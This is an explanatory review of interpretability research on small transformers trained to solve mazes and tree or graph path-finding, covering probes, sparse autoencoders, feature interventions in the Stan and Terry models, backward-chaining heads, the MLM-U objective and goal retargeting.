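In jirpy, the maze became easier to read during the periods when the model's maze-solving improved most sharply. The team described this in 2023 as "suggestive but incomplete evidence" that the representation plays a causal role. It gave the finding more weight in the workshop version, whose abstract mentions the "sharp increase in generalization performance" and leaves out the spatial embeddings and the reconstruction from a single token. The team also added "linearly" to the title.

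The two improvements may have a common cause. For example, Jirpy could have learned in that period to match each cell with its connections, which would help it write valid paths and also make walls easier to read at PATH_START, even if it never used the information stored there. A better test is to change the representation and measure the effect on performance. *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) describes an experiment closer to this, in which researchers explicitly trained some transformers to represent the state of a Rubik's Cube. The state was then easier to read from those models, and overwriting it changed their next moves more reliably than in models without this training.

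Hallway never developed a clear linear representation of the maze. On the poster, Ivanitskiy and colleagues conclude that such representations do not form in transformers that only need to follow paths. That is plausible, since a model that only follows corridors doesn't need to represent distant parts of the maze, but comparing these two models can't establish it. Hallway has half as many layers as jirpy and about an eighth of the parameters, and it trained on fewer mazes with shorter paths. To isolate the effect of the task, the team would have had to train a model of jirpy's size on mazes without forks.

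The team had not yet shown that any one model contains both an adjacency head and a clear maze representation. They found the adjacency head in hallway, which has no clear maze representation, and the maze representation in jirpy, where they did not identify a head that reads it. In their conclusion, the researchers said they would next work out how "these elementary heads operate over the linear world model".

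## Do the models use these representations, and do they search?

To test whether its models use the information that the 2023 probes read, the maze team tried to change that information and see whether the output changed to match. These first attempts failed. Spies and colleagues write in the follow-up paper that the earlier work "struggled to intervene" on features from linear probes and isolated none with a causal effect. They give no numbers for this work, so it is hard to tell how thorough the attempts were.

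Spies and seven colleagues posted the follow-up in December 2024 and revised it in March 2025. Spies, Ivanitskiy and Räuker had been on the camp team. The eight authors count a representation as a world model only if it mirrors the structure of the task and also affects what the model does, so an accurate probe is not enough evidence of one.

### Stan and Terry

The researchers trained a range of transformers and picked the best one for each of two ways of encoding token order. One, Stan, learns a separate vector for each position in the prompt and solves 96.6% of mazes. The other, Terry, uses rotary encodings, which represent relative positions, and solves 94.3%. Both have six layers and about 19 million parameters, twice as many as jirpy. The researchers trained them on fully connected 5×5 mazes and sparser 6×6 ones.

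These mazes have no loops, so a model that solves 96.6% of them must get at least 96.6% of first steps right. Jirpy got 86.7% right on its 6×6 mazes, and simple shortcuts get about two thirds right. The sparse mazes may have few forks, which would tilt the comparison in favor of the model that solves them, but shortcuts are still a poor explanation for a score this high.

### Where the models store connections

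Some first-layer attention heads attend from the semicolon that ends each connection to the connection's two cells, which are one and three tokens earlier, and copy them to the semicolon's position. Three of Stan's eight first-layer heads and all four of Terry's do this.

Stan's attention heads specialise by position on the grid. If the cells were coloured like a chessboard, every connection would join a light cell to a dark one. One head attends mainly to cells of one colour and another to cells of the other colour, and a third head also contributes. Terry's heads show a weaker version of this pattern.

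After about the hundredth token, Stan's heads instead attend five and seven tokens back, to the cells of the previous connection. A full 5×5 maze has 24 connections, which take 96 tokens, so the shift may occur only because later positions were rare or absent in Stan's training data. It could also partly explain why Stan fails on longer prompts.

To find out what the semicolons store, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each model's residual stream after the first layer. The motivation for this method is that a vector of 512 numbers can hold more than 512 features if their directions overlap. An SAE is a second network that tries to separate them. In its usual form, it computes:

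```
f    = ReLU(E · x + b)          feature values, mostly zero
x'   = D · f + c                reconstruction of x
loss = |x − x'|² + λ · Σ f      error plus a penalty on active features
```

Here x is the residual stream, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training adjusts E, D, b and c. The researchers used 2,048 features, four times as many as there are numbers in x. On average, about 21 features were active at a time in Terry and 28 in Stan. Each model's average prediction error did not change when the rest of the model ran on the reconstructions instead of x.

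An SAE's features come without labels, so the researchers still had to work out which features stood for which connections. They first compared mazes with and without a given connection. This worked only some of the time, partly because adding a connection can change the route, which also changes features related to the route. They had more success with decision trees, which classify examples through a series of tests, such as whether a certain feature is above a certain value. For each connection, they trained a tree on 10,000 examples to predict from the features at a semicolon whether that connection was present. The features that the tree tested were the relevant ones.

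In Terry, a single feature was almost always enough. Stan needed two, one specific to the connection and one that all connections shared. The researchers speculate that this is why steering with probes had failed in models with learned position encodings. A probe supplies one direction, and moving the activations along it would also disturb the shared feature.

If that is right, steering with a probe should work in Terry, but they report no such test. The probes' location may also have mattered, since the 2023 probes read the maze at PATH_START, the end of the prompt. If jirpy, too, keeps the maze's connections at the semicolons and reads them from there while writing the path, changing a copy at PATH_START would have little effect.

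The researchers also tested whether the heads produce these features. They replaced a head's output at the semicolon with its average over 500 examples without the connection, then measured the effect on the connection's feature. In Stan, each head affected the features for the cells it attends to. The effects in Terry were noticeable but formed no clear pattern.

### Adding and removing connections

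Spies and colleagues added a connection by setting its feature, at every semicolon in the prompt, to the highest value they had observed. They removed one by setting its feature to zero. The intervention succeeded if the model then behaved as though it were in the altered maze. They ran 200 examples per connection and counted only mazes that the model had solved beforehand. In one example, they switched on Terry's feature for the connection between (1,2) and (1,3), and Terry wrote a path through an opening that was not in the prompt.

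Adding connections worked better than removing them. The researchers suggest this is because the models rely more on evidence that a connection is present than on evidence that it is absent. But removing a connection also leaves its two cells in the prompt, where later layers might still use them.

The paper's text gives a success rate only for Stan, where adding a connection worked in 35% of cases. A model that ignored these features would be unlikely to start using a passage missing from its prompt, so even 35% is good evidence that Stan uses them. The rate may have been lower because the researchers switched on only the specific feature and not the shared one.

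Removal never worked in Stan, but this is little evidence about how Stan uses connections. The test starts from a maze with one additional connection, and Stan fails on those prompts even without the intervention because they are longer than any in its training data. Yet it can sometimes solve the same maze when the researchers add the connection internally instead of in the prompt. Its difficulty with larger mazes therefore seems to come at least partly from the position encodings rather than the number of connections.

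The interventions establish that the models use their stored connections, which the 2023 paper could not show. They do not show how the models choose a route, because a model that searches, one that fills in dead ends and one that follows corridors would all respond to a new opening. Adding an opening many steps ahead and checking whether the model's first step changes would be more informative. The published success rates do not separate out such cases, and the study of attention heads covers only the first of six layers.

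### Working backwards from the goal

More is known about how small transformers find routes through graphs, networks of nodes joined by edges. The prompt is much like a maze prompt: it lists the edges, a goal and a start. At a 2023 hackathon, Sheshadri, Levoso and colleagues found attention heads that seemed to trace a path back from the goal (*Interpreting Planning in Transformers*, 2023). They then studied the mechanism in detail with other researchers (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, 2024).

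Their transformer has six layers and 1.2 million parameters, the same as hallway. It learned from 150,000 random 16-node trees, in which every node has at most two children and the goal has none. It wrote the whole path from the root to the goal correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

Suppose that A is the root, with children B and C, and that the goal E is a child of B. The model must choose between B and C:

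1. The first layer copies each parent to the token of its child, much as Stan and Terry gather two cells at a semicolon. It also copies the goal, E, to the last position in the prompt.
2. The second layer looks for the edge that ends in E, finds B → E, and copies B to the last position.
3. The third layer does the same for B and finds A. Since A is the current node, the next step must be B.

With six layers, the model can climb five edges this way. Brinkmann and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing a head's output with the same head's output on a different tree, one that had the same node at the relevant height above the goal. If the head only passes on that node, the replacement should make no difference. For paths of up to five steps, the model kept close to 100% of its performance.

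For longer paths, the model also climbs from other nodes at the same time and stores the resulting pieces of path at tokens it doesn't otherwise need, such as commas. It then joins the pieces at the last position. When the researchers replaced the stored pieces with those from another tree, predictions hardly changed for distances up to five but changed significantly for longer ones.

The model also has a heuristic for difficult cases. The heads in the last two layers raise the score of each edge's parent node and lower the score of its child, except for edges leaving the current node. For most nodes in the middle of the tree, the two effects roughly cancel. Leaf nodes elsewhere in the tree lose score, while the current node's children gain score if they have children. This amounts to avoiding dead ends one step long, like the simple rule for mazes in the first section.

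The climb counts as search by the maze team's definition, because the model works out future steps before it chooses the next one. But the model never has to compare alternatives, since every node has only one parent. Maze connections have no parent-to-child direction, so a model working backwards from the target may reach a fork with two or three ways on, and it would need something more than this algorithm. Sheshadri and colleagues found similar heads in the early layers of a model trained on graphs with several possible routes, but they could not explain its later layers. The detailed analysis of the tree model is also limited to prompts that list the edges from the bottom of the tree upwards, although the model trained on shuffled lists.

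### Merging sets of reachable nodes

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* describes a faster method, in graphs where a node can have several parents. The edges have directions and never form a cycle, and the model only has to name the next node on a path to the goal. For each node, the model stores a set of nodes that can be reached from it. If A's set includes B, a layer can add everything in B's set to A's. When both sets extend four steps, the merged set can extend eight, so the reach can double with every layer, while Brinkmann and colleagues' model climbs one edge per layer. NicholasKees and janus had doubted that a transformer could enumerate enough states for search in a single pass, but in small graphs it can do so by processing all nodes in parallel.

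The researchers reconstructed the model's computation without assuming this algorithm. They changed individual attention weights to see which ones affected the answer, then changed parts of the input to see what information those weights depended on. They did this for 2,000 inputs and found the merging pattern in almost all of them, but not in an untrained model. Many merges did not use the largest sets available, so the model often falls short of doubling. It may also use other methods.

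Whether a model learned to search depended on its training examples. The researchers measured difficulty by lookahead, roughly the number of steps a model must examine to tell the right branch from a wrong one. Random graphs usually need a lookahead of only one or two, and a model trained on them did badly on harder cases. A model trained on an even mix of lookaheads was nearly perfect. A model trained on lookaheads of up to 12 could also solve cases that needed 13 or 14, but no higher.

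This result bears on the maze project because most steps in RDFS mazes require no lookahead, so training on them mainly rewards following corridors. Training on mazes chosen for an even mix of difficult forks might produce a model that searches more reliably.

The researchers trained 14 copies of an eight-layer model at each graph size, and the share that learned the task fell almost to zero as the graphs grew. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, bigger models did not consistently need less training to find the solution. Letting models write out intermediate steps made the task easier to learn, but larger graphs remained difficult.

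The paper suggests that future transformers will not solve this task with standard training, which is a lot to infer from small models trained from scratch on one type of problem. It also acknowledges that much larger models, or training that moves from easy to hard examples, might succeed. The experiments are evidence about how small transformers learn to search, but they don't establish a limit on what today's large language models can do.

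### Training a model to fill in the path

A different training objective can also make a large difference in mazes themselves. Nolte, Kitouni and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction*, used the maze team's library to compare ordinary next-token training with an objective called MLM-U:

```
next token:  −Σ log P(next token | all earlier tokens)
MLM-U:       −E log P(hidden tokens | visible tokens)
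```

The E stands for an average over random choices of what to hide. The hidden share varies from almost nothing to almost everything, so the model sometimes has to predict distant parts of a path without seeing the cells in between. A model trained on next-token prediction always sees the correct path so far, and for most steps it can continue along the corridor. At test time, both models generate the path one token at a time.

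The researchers trained models with 8 million parameters on 100,000 RDFS mazes of each size. The table gives the share of 2,000 new mazes in which the whole path was correct.

| Training objective | 5×5 | 10×10 | 15×15 | 20×20 | 30×30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 100% | 45.2% | 24.4% | 20.6% | 18.8% |
| MLM-U | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93.8% |

The low scores for next-token training are partly due to a shortage of data. On 10×10 mazes, the next-token model learned its training examples faster than the MLM-U model but did not generalize as well. Jirpy had 50 times as many mazes to learn from. The two types of model also differ in architecture, though the researchers gave next-token training the design that suited it better. A small technical change, storing position encodings with 32 bits instead of 16, raised the MLM-U score on 30×30 mazes from 40% to 93.8%, so a low score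 doesn't necessarily mean a model can't plan.

On another set of mazes, the researchers compared MLM-U with published results for models trained on a record of the A* algorithm's search as well as its solution. One such model, with 175 million parameters, solved 70.2% of the 30×30 mazes, compared with 19.3% without the search record. The MLM-U model solved 85.5% with 8 million parameters and no search record. Nolte and colleagues did not look inside their models, so they can't say whether MLM-U produces search or better heuristics. Anyone who does look inside them could use Stan and Terry for comparison.

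### Newer work on algorithms inside transformers

Studies that trace a whole algorithm are still uncommon. In *Position: We Need An Algorithmic Understanding of Generative AI*, Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025) call research on the algorithms that language models learn "sparse", and they chose search for their case study.

*Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that even a one-layer transformer can find paths in a tree in either direction if it writes out its reasoning step by step. The maze models can't write out their reasoning, because they output only the path.

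Kniazev and Fijalkow come closer to a full explanation for Sudoku. Besides a representation of the board, they found neurons in the last layer that each detect when a particular cell has only one possible digit left, and then promote that digit. This connects a world model to a decision, a connection still missing for mazes. But filling in such a cell requires no lookahead.

Outside this line of work, two groups found that an agent trained by reinforcement learning plans far ahead by searching in both directions, according to the blog post *Searching for Goals*. The agent's environment makes it infeasible to test whether researchers could give that search a new goal.

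### The second camp project and retargeting

Changing the goal of a search, or retargeting it, was one of the maze project's original aims. In 2023, tilmanr and colleagues called it "particularly exciting" as a long-term experiment, and Ivanitskiy and colleagues listed it among the next steps on their poster. Ivanitskiy, Räuker and Spies then proposed a project for the 2024 AI Safety Camp, *Understanding Search and Goal Representations in Transformers*, to study how transformers represent goals internally and "whether they exist at all". One of its research directions is retargeting maze models.

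The team does not appear to have published any results on this. All three project leads co-wrote the follow-up paper on Stan and Terry, but its interventions change the maze, not the target.

Other experiments come closer to showing that models use these representations. Sheshadri and colleagues inserted activations from a run with a different goal into their tree model, and this strongly affected which branch it preferred. Changing the goal token worked only before the first layer, because that layer copies the goal elsewhere. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues found representations of the goal in a maze-solving network trained by reinforcement learning, and used them to steer the network towards chosen squares. Steering worked less well for squares far from the route between the bottom-left corner, where the agent starts,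 and the top-right corner.

In the maze team's standard setup, anyone can change the target by editing the prompt. Retargeting would be more useful for a goal that the prompt doesn't state. The 2024 proposal points out that mazes allow such implied goals, and Ivanitskiy's original plan for secret target labels would have been one way to create them.
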